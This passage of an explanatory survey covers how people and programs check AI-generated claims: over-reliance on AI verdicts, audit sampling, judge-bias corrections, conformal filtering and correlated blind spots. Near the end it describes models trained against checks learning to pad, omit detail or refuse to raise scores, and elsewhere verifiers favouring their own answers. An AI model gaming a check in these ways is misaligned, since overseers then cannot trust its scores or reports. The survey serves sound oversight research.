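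The list of predicted inferences can never be complete, because what people infer depends on what they already know and on why they think the writer mentioned something. A colleague of Lind's who remembers the inquiry will read the sentence about her move differently from a stranger. The same-units argument also applies to the longer list, because two texts that yield the same claims and the same predicted inferences still get the same verdict. Only the complete text and its context lose nothing, and checking those means judging the whole, without the convenience that made extraction attractive.

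Even a correction can suggest something new. If the biographer adds that Lind was not a subject of the inquiry, the source supports the addition, but some readers will wonder why the biographer thought it necessary.

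## Do these checks make human reviewers more accurate?

Structured checks can make human reviewers more accurate, but in the experiments so far this has depended on which parts of the output the reviewers see. Quotations from sources usually help. A verdict with an explanation helps when it is right, but many people also accept it when it is wrong.

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most thorough test, using a checker that split sentences into claims and left its least confident cases to people. The checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on examples of people splitting, researching and judging sentences. The test used 1,918 sentences from answers that the Gemini app, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as correct. The researchers then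 paid online workers, selected for general competence but not for fact-checking skill, to rate the same sentences.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

The AI agreed with the labels on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for a majority vote among several raters. An appendix gives 84.7% for what seems to be the same vote. By either figure the AI was more accurate, so replacing all its verdicts with human ones would have made the results worse.

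However, the AI was much less accurate when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdict for those 280 and the AI's for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%. A later group of raters could see the AI's search results and the evidence it quoted. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the overall accuracy to 91.3%.

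The arithmetic shows how far this can go. If people rate a share $r$ of the sentences with accuracy $h$, and the AI has accuracy $a$ on the ones it keeps, the overall accuracy is

$$
A=(1-r)\,a+r\,h.
$$

Here $r$ is 280/1,918, or about 0.146, and the published figures imply that $a$ is about 0.924. Even if the reviewers never made a mistake, $A$ would only be 93.5%. When $A$ is 91.3%, about 168 verdicts are wrong, and about 125 of those are for sentences that no person sees. More accurate reviewers can't correct those 125 errors, so someone would also have to audit some of the confident verdicts.

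Routing by confidence works only if the AI is more accurate when it is more confident, and if people's accuracy falls less than the AI's on hard cases. Both were true here. But Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

Raters also worked more slowly with evidence, at 14.8 sentences an hour compared with 25 unaided, so one pass over the 280 sentences would take about 19 hours rather than 11. Reaching 84.5% also took several raters per sentence. With five ratings each, the 280 sentences would take about 95 hours, more than the 76 hours for one person to rate all 1,918 unaided. A single rater with evidence averaged 75.1% on the doubtful sentences, which would make overall accuracy about 89.8%. So one overseer working for 19 hours could improve on the AI's accuracy by about two percentage points.

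### Evidence helps, but verdicts can mislead

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong AI judgment that one would have rejected without help. It is hard to observe in a single reviewer, because nobody knows what that person would otherwise have decided. Jain and colleagues therefore compared ten groups of raters, averaging about 72 people each. Nine groups saw different selections from the AI's output, ranging from search results alone to a full list of claims with reasoning, judgments and a confidence score. The tenth saw none of it. The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences.

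| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus claims, reasoning and judgments | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%.)

The fuller display made raters about 15 points more accurate when the AI was right and about 16 points less accurate when it was wrong. The two effects partly cancelled out, leaving a small overall gain that could easily be due to chance. Quoted evidence was the only form of assistance that significantly improved overall accuracy, and it didn't measurably reduce accuracy when the AI was wrong. One likely reason is that a quotation can be accurate and useful even if the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it.

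Raters over-relied on the AI assistant despite warnings in the tutorial and on every display that it could make mistakes. In a separate test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and judgments still relied on it too much. Raters also over-relied on the AI when they saw only its overall judgment and a confidence score, so long, persuasive reasoning wasn't the only cause.

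Jain and colleagues also tried a form of debate, in which raters saw one AI output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it wasn't. This caused no measurable over-reliance, but it also didn't help when the AI was right. Raters had twice as much text to read as in the next longest display, and many may have ignored it. The researchers hadn't trained the model to argue for both sides, so this was a weak test of debate.

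The most successful display left out the list of claims and the verdicts, which are the most visible parts of a structured check. Splitting the text into claims may still have helped, because the AI had used the claims to guide its searches and choose its quotations. Raters who saw only the raw search results did no better than those without help, so the benefit seems to have come from the selection of evidence.

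Would the fuller display be better for sentences on which the AI is more reliable? Suppose the accuracies in the table also held for other sentences, and let $p$ be the probability that the AI is right. Raters would then score

$$
0.64+0.153\,p\quad\text{with evidence, and}\quad 0.45+0.41\,p\quad\text{with the fuller display.}
$$

Raters are more accurate with the fuller display than with the evidence display when $p$ is above about 0.74, but above about 0.76 the AI alone is more accurate than raters with either display. Showing people the verdicts is therefore the best choice only in this narrow range. People probably do better on easier sentences, so these exact numbers won't hold elsewhere, but the experiment showed the same pattern. Where the AI was more confident, raters did better with some of the fuller displays than with the evidence display, but the AI alone did better still.

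### What practice changes

Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice. Unaided individuals now scored 82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%, and 74.1% on the 280 doubtful ones. Quoted evidence no longer gave them a measurable advantage. The full display, with judgments and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the doubtful sentences to 70.0%. This makes sense, because the AI was right on only 60.5% of those sentences, and a rater who is right on 74% will usually become less accurate by deferring to it.

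These results also cast some doubt on the 91.3%. Raters in that experiment could have taken part in the earlier ones, so practice may explain part of the gain over 89.3%. When practised raters were tested under both conditions in the same round, the combined accuracy with majority votes was 90.5% with evidence and 90.3% without it. The results therefore support routing doubtful sentences to people more strongly than they support giving those people any particular kind of help.

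The experiment can't show whether the same methods would help someone judge a whole report. Each rating concerned a single sentence, and a report can mislead even when every sentence in it is accurate. The labels also came from people, so the AI was marked wrong whenever it was right and the trained fact-checkers were wrong. This makes the experiment a poor guide to supervising systems that know more than the people who write the labels. Newer checkers will be more accurate than one built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could leave fewer cases where people can improve on their judgments.

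The scoring also counted "Can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer. In real oversight, that answer would be more useful than a wrong guess, because someone else could then look at the case.

### Explanations that persuade when they are wrong

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found much the same problem with an earlier model. They asked 80 online workers to judge claims from a game in which players write statements about Wikipedia articles to fool one another. Half of the claims were true. For each claim, ChatGPT read ten retrieved passages and explained whether the claim was true. Its verdict was right 78% of the time.

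People who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time. Passages raised this to 73% and explanations to 74%, but the two were not equally helpful when ChatGPT was wrong.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
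| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People shown a wrong explanation did worse than chance. Some of those who weren't misled had noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT rejected a claim about where the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried, then gave facts that confirmed it. A more capable model would probably contradict itself less often, giving readers fewer signs that an explanation is wrong.

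Showing people arguments for both sides of a claim reduced their over-reliance on ChatGPT, but also removed much of the benefit they got when ChatGPT was right. This happened because ChatGPT could also argue well for a false claim, sometimes by inventing a fact. For example, one claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in all-time wins, when he was fifth. ChatGPT's argument for the claim repeated that he was third.

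Adding passages to the explanation didn't clearly solve the problem either. People who saw both were no more accurate than people who saw only passages, and they took 2.7 minutes per claim, compared with 2.5 for passages alone and 1.0 for an explanation alone. With only 16 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, it gives little support to the idea that reviewers will reliably ignore a bad verdict when the source is next to it.

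### Speed and missed errors

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used something much closer to a fixed-field check and measured both time and accuracy. In it, 162 people reviewed records extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each record had five fields: the location of the study, the technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. The researchers made about 30% of the answers wrong by replacing correct ones with plausible errors.

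The group that could open the whole article was 85.7% accurate and accepted 71.5% of the answers. A second group, which saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, was 83.1% accurate and accepted 64.7%. A third, which saw an AI's explanation, was 80.8% accurate and accepted 86.5%. The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but the groups accepted very different shares of the answers.

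Those figures are enough to estimate how many wrong answers got through. If $A$ is the share of answers that people accept, $C$ their accuracy and $w$ the share of answers that are wrong, the share of wrong answers they accept is

$$
f=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{A-C}{2w}.
$$

The last three columns of the table use this formula, with $w=0.3$.

| What people saw | Time per answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Errors caught per hour |
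|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 s | 26% | 9% | 17 |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 s | 19% | 16% | 26 |
| AI explanation | 25.4 s | 60% | 2% | 17 |

So the group with explanations worked almost twice as fast as the group with whole articles, but it missed more than twice as large a share of the errors and caught no more of them per hour. Overall accuracy hides this because most of the answers were right, and people who accept nearly everything will be right about most of them. The group with paragraphs caught the most errors per hour, though it also rejected the most correct answers. (The hourly figures are rough, because Irons and colleagues timed only the judgments that were correct.)

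The design probably exaggerates the harm from explanations. The researchers told participants that a different AI would explain whether it thought the answer was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes objected anyway, but an honest checker would object more often. On the other hand, the researchers left out articles for which participants had hardly opened the supporting information, and a real reviewer in a hurry might tick answers without opening anything.

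The results also varied by type of field. For the location and the technology, accuracy was similar in all three groups. For threats, findings and recommendations, which required a list or a summary, people with explanations were significantly less accurate than people with the whole article. Irons and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, but it fits the pattern that short factual fields are the easiest to check. It also means that explanations are most likely to mislead reviewers on the fields where they most want help.

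Whether assistance saves time depends on what people would do without it. The participants who had to find an answer in a long article saved time with any summary of the evidence, but in Jain and colleagues' experiment, every form of assistance made raters slower. Raters given only search results were slowed the most, perhaps because they had so much to read.

In another trial, people extracted data from papers on emerging infectious diseases, with and without a language model. *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* reports average times of 27.5 minutes with the model and 34.5 without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Every item was correct in both conditions, 9 out of 9 and 11 out of 11, so the trial can't show whether people would have noticed a mistake by the model.

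### Linking text to data fields

A tool can also help reviewers compare text with its source more quickly, instead of giving them verdicts. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced SymGen, in which a model writes from a table of data. Wherever the text needs a value from the table, the model inserts a field name, and a program replaces the name with the value. Readers can then hover over a number to see which cell it came from.

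The researchers tested this on summaries of basketball games. Sixty people each checked four summaries, two with links and two without. On average, half of the summaries contained an error, which the researchers had planted by replacing one field with another of nearly the same value. In a practice example, a summary gave a player 38 points when he had scored 37. The link showed that the 38 was his team's three-point shooting percentage.

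With links, people took 1.98 minutes per summary instead of 2.50, a saving of about 20%. They were no better at finding the errors but felt slightly more confident, which the results did not justify. The time saving is still useful, because it came without a measurable loss of accuracy and did not require anyone to trust a verdict.

Three of the researchers examined the links in 20 summaries and found more than 99% correct. A program that only searched the table for matching values got fewer than half right, because the same number often appears in many cells. Links of this kind would suit dates and amounts, but Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that the words around a correct value can still be wrong. If a model writes that Mara Lind received her PhD in 1998 and links 1998 to the cell "licentiate, year", anyone who checks the link can see the mistake. A sentence claiming that she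 moved because of a fraud inquiry could still mislead even if every date in it had a correct link.

### Objections are safer than ticks

When George and Stuhlmüller tested factored verification at Elicit in 2023, the people checking a small sample of claims initially missed over half of the real hallucinations and found those only after reading the model's reasoning. This seems at first to contradict the warnings about AI reasoning. Non-expert contractors had also struggled, with only 38% agreement on unsupported claims.

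But GPT-4's objections were often wrong. George and Stuhlmüller inspected about a hundred of its verdicts and agreed with 66% of the "unsupported" ones, so GPT-4 overcounted hallucinations by about 50%. They agreed with all of the "supported" verdicts, but that agreement is limited evidence of accuracy, because people who miss over half of the errors when they read unaided would probably also miss some of the errors in claims that GPT-4 had passed.

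The difference from the DeepMind experiment may arise because reviewers respond differently to objections and ticks. An objection names a possible error, and a reviewer who looks at the source can usually dismiss it if it is mistaken. A tick gives the reviewer a reason to stop looking, so if it is wrong, the error stays in the text. Neither study tested this explanation directly, and it is only partial, since a reviewer can also accept a bad objection.

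When GPT-4 revised its summaries in response to objections from an automatic check, the estimated number of hallucinations per summary fell from 0.84 to 0.46. Asking GPT-4 to find the faults in a whole summary at once instead increased the number of detected hallucinations. Revising in response to the objections would let fewer errors reach the reviewer, but the same kind of check produced the estimates. An error it can't recognise would survive the revision and be missing from the count.

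### What to put in front of a reviewer

A table of ticked fields shows a reviewer AI judgments with even less to examine than the explanations in these experiments. Reviewers will probably accept many of the wrong ticks, especially if most of the ticks they have seen were right. For Lind's degree, a better table would put "PhD, Uppsala, 1998" next to the source's entries for both her licentiate and her PhD, and hide the verdict until the reviewer has decided. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which asking people to make an initial decision before they saw the AI's advice reduced over-reliance. The program could still use its verdicts to choose which records the reviewer sees first.

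Showing people which claims are doubtful may not be enough to change what they do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that splits a model's answer and the scientific papers behind it into claims and evidence. It marks claims in the answer that the papers don't support and claims in the papers that the answer leaves out. Twenty-six researchers used it to edit text written by a language model, and did a similar task with ordinary source citations.

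Participants trusted the model significantly less after using PaperTrail, but they changed its text no more than before. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this to limited time, a cluttered interface and the mental effort of editing. The amount of editing is a crude measure of error correction, because fixing a wrong year takes far fewer keystrokes than rewriting a harmless paragraph. Even so, the result is discouraging for designs that rely on a busy expert to act on a long list of warnings.

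None of these experiments isolates the effect of showing people a list of claims. *EvidenceLens* (2026), a paper on a system for checking answers about company finances, proposes an experiment that would do so. Each of four groups would see either the answer alone, the answer with citations, a list of its claims, or the full interface, which arranges claims and evidence in a grid. The researchers would measure how many unsupported claims people find, how often they raise false alarms and how long they take to locate a contradiction. This would show whether splitting an answer into claims helps human reviewers as well as the program.

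For now, the best-supported design is a short quotation with enough context to judge it and a quick way to open the full source, much as *Designing AI factual claims for "easy verification"* recommends. Limits on quotation length can make this difficult in ordinary chatbots. According to one commenter on that post, the instructions for Anthropic's Claude app limit quotations to fewer than 15 words for copyright reasons, whereas the quotations that helped Jain and colleagues' raters were usually a couple of sentences long.

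## How much does a passed check prove, and how much must a person still audit?

A claim that has passed a structured check is more likely to be right than an unchecked one, but some errors always get through. The number depends on how often each step of the check fails. A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of how many errors remain and how much a person still has to read.

### A thousand claims with fifty errors

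Suppose a model writes a report with 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrong. The check catches a wrong claim only if the schema can represent it, the extractor picks it up, the program finds the right source, and the verifier judges the claim correctly. The success rates below are hypothetical.

| Step | Success rate | Errors still catchable | Errors lost here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema covers the error | 90% | 45.0 | 5.0 |
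| Extractor picks it up | 97% | 43.7 | 1.4 |
| Program finds the right source | 90% | 39.3 | 4.4 |
| Verifier judges correctly | 85% | 33.4 | 5.9 |

Multiplying the four rates gives the share of errors caught:

$$0.90\times0.97\times0.90\times0.85\approx0.67.$$

So the check catches about 33 errors and misses about 17. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 950 correct claims, a person receives about 81 flagged claims, of which 41% are wrong. The other 919 claims pass, and about 1.8% of them are wrong.

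That is a good use of the reviewer's time. At 25 claims an hour, the pace of the unaided raters at Google DeepMind, a reviewer would need a little over three hours to check the flagged claims and 40 hours to check the whole report. But even a perfect verifier would leave almost 11 errors, because it never receives the right source for those claims. Past a certain point, improving the schema or the search catches more errors than improving the verifier.

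### Reading a sample of the passed claims

In practice nobody knows the four success rates exactly, so the 1.8% is a guess. A person can test it by reading a random sample of the passed claims. If a share $q$ of them is wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in $n$ claims is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With $q=1.8\%$, a 95% chance of finding at least one error requires checking about 164 claims, or six and a half hours of reading. (The formula assumes a very large pool of claims. With only 919, checking about 150 would be enough.) The sample would contain about three errors on average, leaving nearly 14 in the rest of the report, so an audit of this size can measure the error rate but not clean up the text.

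The measurement is also imprecise. Three errors in 164 claims are consistent with a true error rate from about 0.4% to 5%, and the top of that range is the same as the rate before any checking.

If a sample of $n$ claims contains no errors, the highest error rate $q$ that remains plausible at 95% confidence is roughly $3/n$, which comes from setting $(1-q)^n$ to 0.05 and solving for $q$. Three hundred clean claims put the rate below about 1%. Thirty clean claims, already more than most readers would check, only rule out rates above about 10%.

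The sample should come from the original text, not from the list of extracted claims. In the example, more than six of the missed errors were never on that list, either because the schema had no place for them or because the extractor skipped them.

The rule also assumes that the auditor recognises every error. In the experiment on articles about threatened animals, people who could read the whole article still accepted about 26% of the wrong answers. An auditor who misses errors at that rate effectively inspects only 222 of 300 claims, which raises the bound from 1% to about 1.4%.

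### Estimating the error rate from the flags

The flag rate can't stand in for the error rate, even though the verifier has already judged all 1,000 claims and relying on a small human sample alone seems wasteful. In the example, the check flags 8.1% of the claims when 5% are wrong.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It is the same algebra that gave the range of true support rates for research agents. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it for a flag rate $f$:

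$$\hat\theta=\frac{f-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

Here TPR is the share of errors that the check flags, and FPR is the share of correct claims that it flags. With the figures from the example, $(0.081-0.05)/(0.668-0.05)$ gives 5%, as it should.

The correction is fragile when errors are rare, because most flags are false alarms. If the false alarm rate is really 5% but someone believes it is 4%, the estimate rises to 6.5%. If they believe it is 7%, the estimate falls to 1.8%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites older epidemiology work which found that the corrected figure can have a larger average error than the uncorrected one. The problem is worse with a weaker judge, because the formula divides by the difference between the judge's detection rate and its false alarm rate.

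Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating the two rates separately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the average of many automatic labels and subtract the verifier's average mistake on a few claims that people have labelled too. If $\hat y$ is 1 when the verifier flags a claim and $y$ is 1 when a person finds it wrong, then with $N$ automatic labels and $n$ human ones

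$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat y_j-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat y_i-y_i).$$

Suppose a person labels 200 more claims of the same kind and finds 10 errors, while the verifier flags 16 of the 200. The verifier overstates the error rate by 3 points (8% instead of 5%), so the estimate for the report is 8.1% minus 3 points, or 5.1%. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a poor verifier makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

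How precise is it? Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give formulas for the variance of each method. Applied to the example, with 200 human labels and 1,000 automatic ones, they produce these approximate 95% margins around the true rate of 5%:

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±3.0 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±6.0 points |
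| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | ±2.7 points |

The tuned version gives the automatic labels less weight when they are noisy. It is the only method here that does better than ignoring the verifier, and the gain is small. With so few errors, the verifier's false alarms add more noise than its verdicts remove. Automatic labels help more when the error rate is closer to one half and when the verifier is better.

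Real judges can have the same problem. Lee and colleagues had seven models judge which of two chatbot answers people prefer, using data from Chatbot Arena. With the Rogan-Gladen correction, none of the seven gave a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels alone. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest, and on an easier benchmark even the older GPT-4.1-mini did better than human labels alone.

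The Rogan-Gladen correction has one advantage over prediction-powered inference, because it still works when the new text has a much higher or lower error rate than the labelled text. Suppose the labelled claims came from reports with 5% errors and the next report has 20%. The check flags 17.4% of the new report's claims. The Rogan-Gladen correction adjusts this to 20%. Prediction-powered inference subtracts about 3 points, the amount by which the check overstated the error rate in the labelled reports, and gives 14.3%.

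This only holds if the verifier catches the same share of errors in both texts, which is doubtful when a different model wrote the new text. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that solved problems with 15 that checked the solutions, and found that stronger models' errors were harder to detect because their wrong solutions were well structured and internally consistent. If the catch rate in the example fell from 67% to 50% without anyone noticing, the Rogan-Gladen estimate of the error rate would be 3.6% instead of 5%. An auditor therefore needs new human labels when the writing model changes.

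### Dropping claims until the rest are safe

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduces conformal factuality, a way to remove errors rather than only estimate how common they are. The method deletes doubtful claims from an answer until everything left is supported with a probability that the user chooses, such as 90%.

The method needs a confidence score for each claim. Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 answer the same question five more times and counted how often the claim came up again. Then, for each answer in a calibration set where people had already labelled every claim, they found the cut-off it would have needed.

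Suppose that in the biography of Mara Lind, "Lind is a chemist" scores 0.9, "her PhD is from Uppsala" 0.8, "she took it in 1998" 0.6 and "she moved to Toronto" 0.4. The last two claims are unsupported, so the lowest safe cut-off for this answer is just above 0.6. If the wrong year had scored 0.85, a safe cut-off would also have removed the true claim about Uppsala.

With $n$ calibration answers and a permitted failure rate $\alpha$, the program sorts these cut-offs from lowest to highest and uses the one in position

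$$k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil.$$

For 99 calibration answers and a 90% target, the program uses the 90th-lowest cut-off. If the new answer is of the same kind as the calibration answers, the cut-off it needs is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with theirs. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the program's cut-off, in which case every remaining claim is supported.

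"Of the same kind" refers to the exchangeability assumption, which treats the calibration answers and the new one as if someone had shuffled them all together and drawn the new one at random. The scores don't have to meet any condition, but bad scores make the method delete more true claims. Bouchard and colleagues found that a simple score, which measures how strongly repeated answers to the same question imply the claim, did as well as or better than more elaborate ones.

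Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 answers from each of three datasets by hand, after finding extensive errors in labels from crowd workers. On biographies, between a quarter and a third of GPT-4's answers had no unsupported claims before filtering. Filtering raised that share to about 80% but removed about half the claims. They counted subjective statements as acceptable, so a biased opinion could pass the filter.

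Higher targets can remove almost all of the claims. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied the method to systems that run several searches, each building on the last. At a 95% target, 95.8 to 97.2% of answers were fully supported, compared with 55.6 to 76.0% before filtering. But only 4 to 31% of claims survived, and about half to 90% of answers were empty. An empty answer counts as fully supported because it contains nothing false. In the worst case, GPT-4o-mini on questions from Google users, under 10% of answers had any content left, and only 72% of those were fully supported.

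Some of this severity comes from the small calibration sets. Rehman and Yeh used 30 answers at a time, and the formula then gives $k=30$ for a 95% target, so the answer that needed the strictest filtering set the cut-off for all the others. A larger set would probably allow a somewhat less strict filter.

A bigger concern is that no person labelled the calibration answers in this study. The model that wrote the answers also labelled which of their claims were supported, although it could see the reference answer while doing so. The guarantee therefore covers claims the model would label as supported. If the model wrongly approves a claim in 10% of the filtered answers, a 95% guarantee drops to 85%. The same model also labelled the test answers, so the published success rates would not show this drop.

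Exchangeability also fails easily. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, calibrated the filter on claims by GPT-4 and used it on answers from smaller open models. The share of fully supported answers could fall below the target, especially on mathematics. The share dropped sharply when the researchers replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding false claims to the calibration set could bring the share back to the target, but the filter then left far more answers empty. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) reports that changing a model's temperature (how random its output is) or compressing the model after calibration can also break the guarantee.

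The guarantee is also an average over many answers. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, tested it on biographies of 8,541 people and found that it held almost exactly overall. But within 77 groups defined by attributes such as sex, the success rate missed the target by an average of as much as 10 points in some set-ups. Methods that account for the groups reduced these gaps, but they require someone to know beforehand which groups matter.

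### When writer and verifier make the same mistakes

All of these methods are weakest where the model is consistently wrong. If it wrongly dates Lind's PhD to 1998 every time, repeated sampling gives the claim the highest possible score. A second model doesn't necessarily help, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On questions with three wrong options, random guessing would produce agreement a third of the time, but two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, so improving accuracy may not solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) reported that models which failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.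 A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one of the models was right on 98.4%.

Those models were answering from memory. A verifier in an extraction check has a source to read, which should break some of the correlation. The closest test is *Verification Mirage* (2026), in which six models judged answers to questions about medical images. Each was given wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. Even after allowing for some verifiers being more lenient and some errors more convincing, the models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found a similar bias towards answers from a model's own family, and more generally from models that solve problems in a similar way. So it makes sense to choose a verifier from a different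 developer, though this only reduces the correlation.

Suppose the verifier in this example misses 30% of the errors because of a shared blind spot (it would have made the same errors itself) and still catches 85% of the rest. The check then catches 23 errors instead of 33, and the error rate among passed claims rises from 1.8% to 2.9%. The reviewer also gets fewer flags, about 71 instead of 81, so the report looks cleaner.

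A second verifier with the same blind spot would catch only three or four more errors while nearly doubling the false alarms. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) proves more generally that if a share $\alpha$ of claims is wrong and a family of checkers is blind to a share $c$ of those errors, no number of checkers from that family can bring the remaining error rate below $\alpha c$. In the example, this limit is 1.5% of all claims, or 15 errors. To go below it requires something from outside the family, such as new evidence, a formal check or a person.

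The best argument for the random audit is that the 3/n rule holds whether or not the steps of the check fail independently, so an audit can expose a blind spot that the calculation leaves out. This works only if the auditor doesn't share the blind spot, and an auditor who reads the verifier's reasoning first may well end up sharing it.

### When the source is wrong

So far, a claim has counted as correct if a source supports it, but some sources are wrong or out of date. Suppose that 1% of the 950 apparently correct claims match a mistaken source. About nine of these pass the check, which raises the share of false claims among those that pass from 1.8% to 2.8%. An auditor who uses the same sources will miss all nine, so even a sample in which the auditor finds no errors puts an upper bound only on the rate of unsupported claims.

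The 1% is a guess and will vary a lot between subjects. Lind's university doesn't change, but her employer might, so a page that was right in 2001 can support a false claim about where she works now.

Consulting a second source helps only if it is independent of the first. If half of all second sources copied from the first, checking them can reveal at most half of the source errors. Three websites that agree on the year of Lind's PhD may all have taken it from one misprint. Several sources also supported Dunn's false claim about precognition.

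Models now add to this problem by writing some of the sources. For example, references invented by models have spread from published papers into the databases that checkers consult. For Lind's degree, the safest source is the university's register, because the university doesn't compile it from the web.

### When one error matters more than the rest

An error rate of 1.8% counts a misspelt street name and a wrong conclusion equally. Suppose that 5 of the 50 errors are serious, and that they mostly concern causes and comparisons, so the schema covers only 40% of them instead of 90%. The overall error rate among passed claims rises only from 1.8% to 2.0%, but the check now misses three or four of the five serious errors.

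Random sampling is a poor way to find the serious errors that pass the check. With three or four such errors among about 920 passed claims, a person would have to read more than half the claims for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It is better to read every claim that the report's main conclusions depend on, whether or not it passed, and to sample the rest at random.

Choosing those claims is hard to automate, because models can disagree about which details matter, as they did with the clinical notes. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) works out how many human labels an evaluation needs when model ratings supplement them. It accepts that models may replace people where the stakes are low and the question is well defined, but keeps expert ratings as the standard for judgments about safety or mental health. A reviewer with ten hours for the example report could read all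 81 flags and about 170 other claims, and would probably do well to choose many of those other claims from the conclusions.

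## What happens when models are trained to pass the checks?

Training a language model to pass a structured check can reduce the number of unsupported claims it makes. It can also teach the model to pad its answers with safe statements, leave out detail or refuse to answer. Any of these can raise the score without making the model more accurate. A reviewer who relies on the check would see a better score in either case.

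### How a score becomes a training signal

Developers can train models on mathematics by rewarding right answers, which a program can recognise. A biography has no answer key, and human checking is far too expensive for the thousands of answers that training requires. A claim-level check can score each answer without a person, provided it is fast enough. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026; first released by Meta in August 2025) used about 4,000 questions with four answers each. The claim-level check VeriScore needed two minutes per answer, so scoring all 16,000 one after another would have taken 22 days. Running its steps in parallel cut this to under five seconds per answer, less than a day in total.

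One way to use the score is to build preference pairs. The model writes ten answers to a question, the check scores them, and a program picks two with very different scores. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the higher-scoring one. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues paired only answers of similar length, because the more accurate answer is often shorter and the model would otherwise learn to write short answers. They also fixed the pairs before training, so the pairs can't correct faults that the model develops during training.

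In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers during training. If it writes $N$ answers to a question and answer $i$ earns reward $R_i$, the advantage of that answer is

$$A_i=R_i-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}R_j.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It therefore reinforces anything that makes an answer score higher than other answers to the same prompt, whether or not the designers wanted it.

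For an answer with $T$ claims, of which evidence supports $S$, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use the reward

$$R=\frac{S}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+S)+\mu J.$$

The first term is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail. In the third, $J$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to a reference model's answer, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The main model used $\lambda=0$ and $\mu=0.1$.

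Reinforcement learning raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average precision on six sets of questions from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 29.0. Unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer, which would roughly halve the errors left for a reviewer to find. GPT-4o preferred the new answers to the original model's 54.4% of the time. Training on preference pairs instead gave almost the same precision, 67.8%, but GPT-4o preferred those answers only 37.8% of the time. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning is better, because the pairs ranked answers by precision alone, while the reinforcement learning reward also counted the judge's preference.

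### One error, no reward

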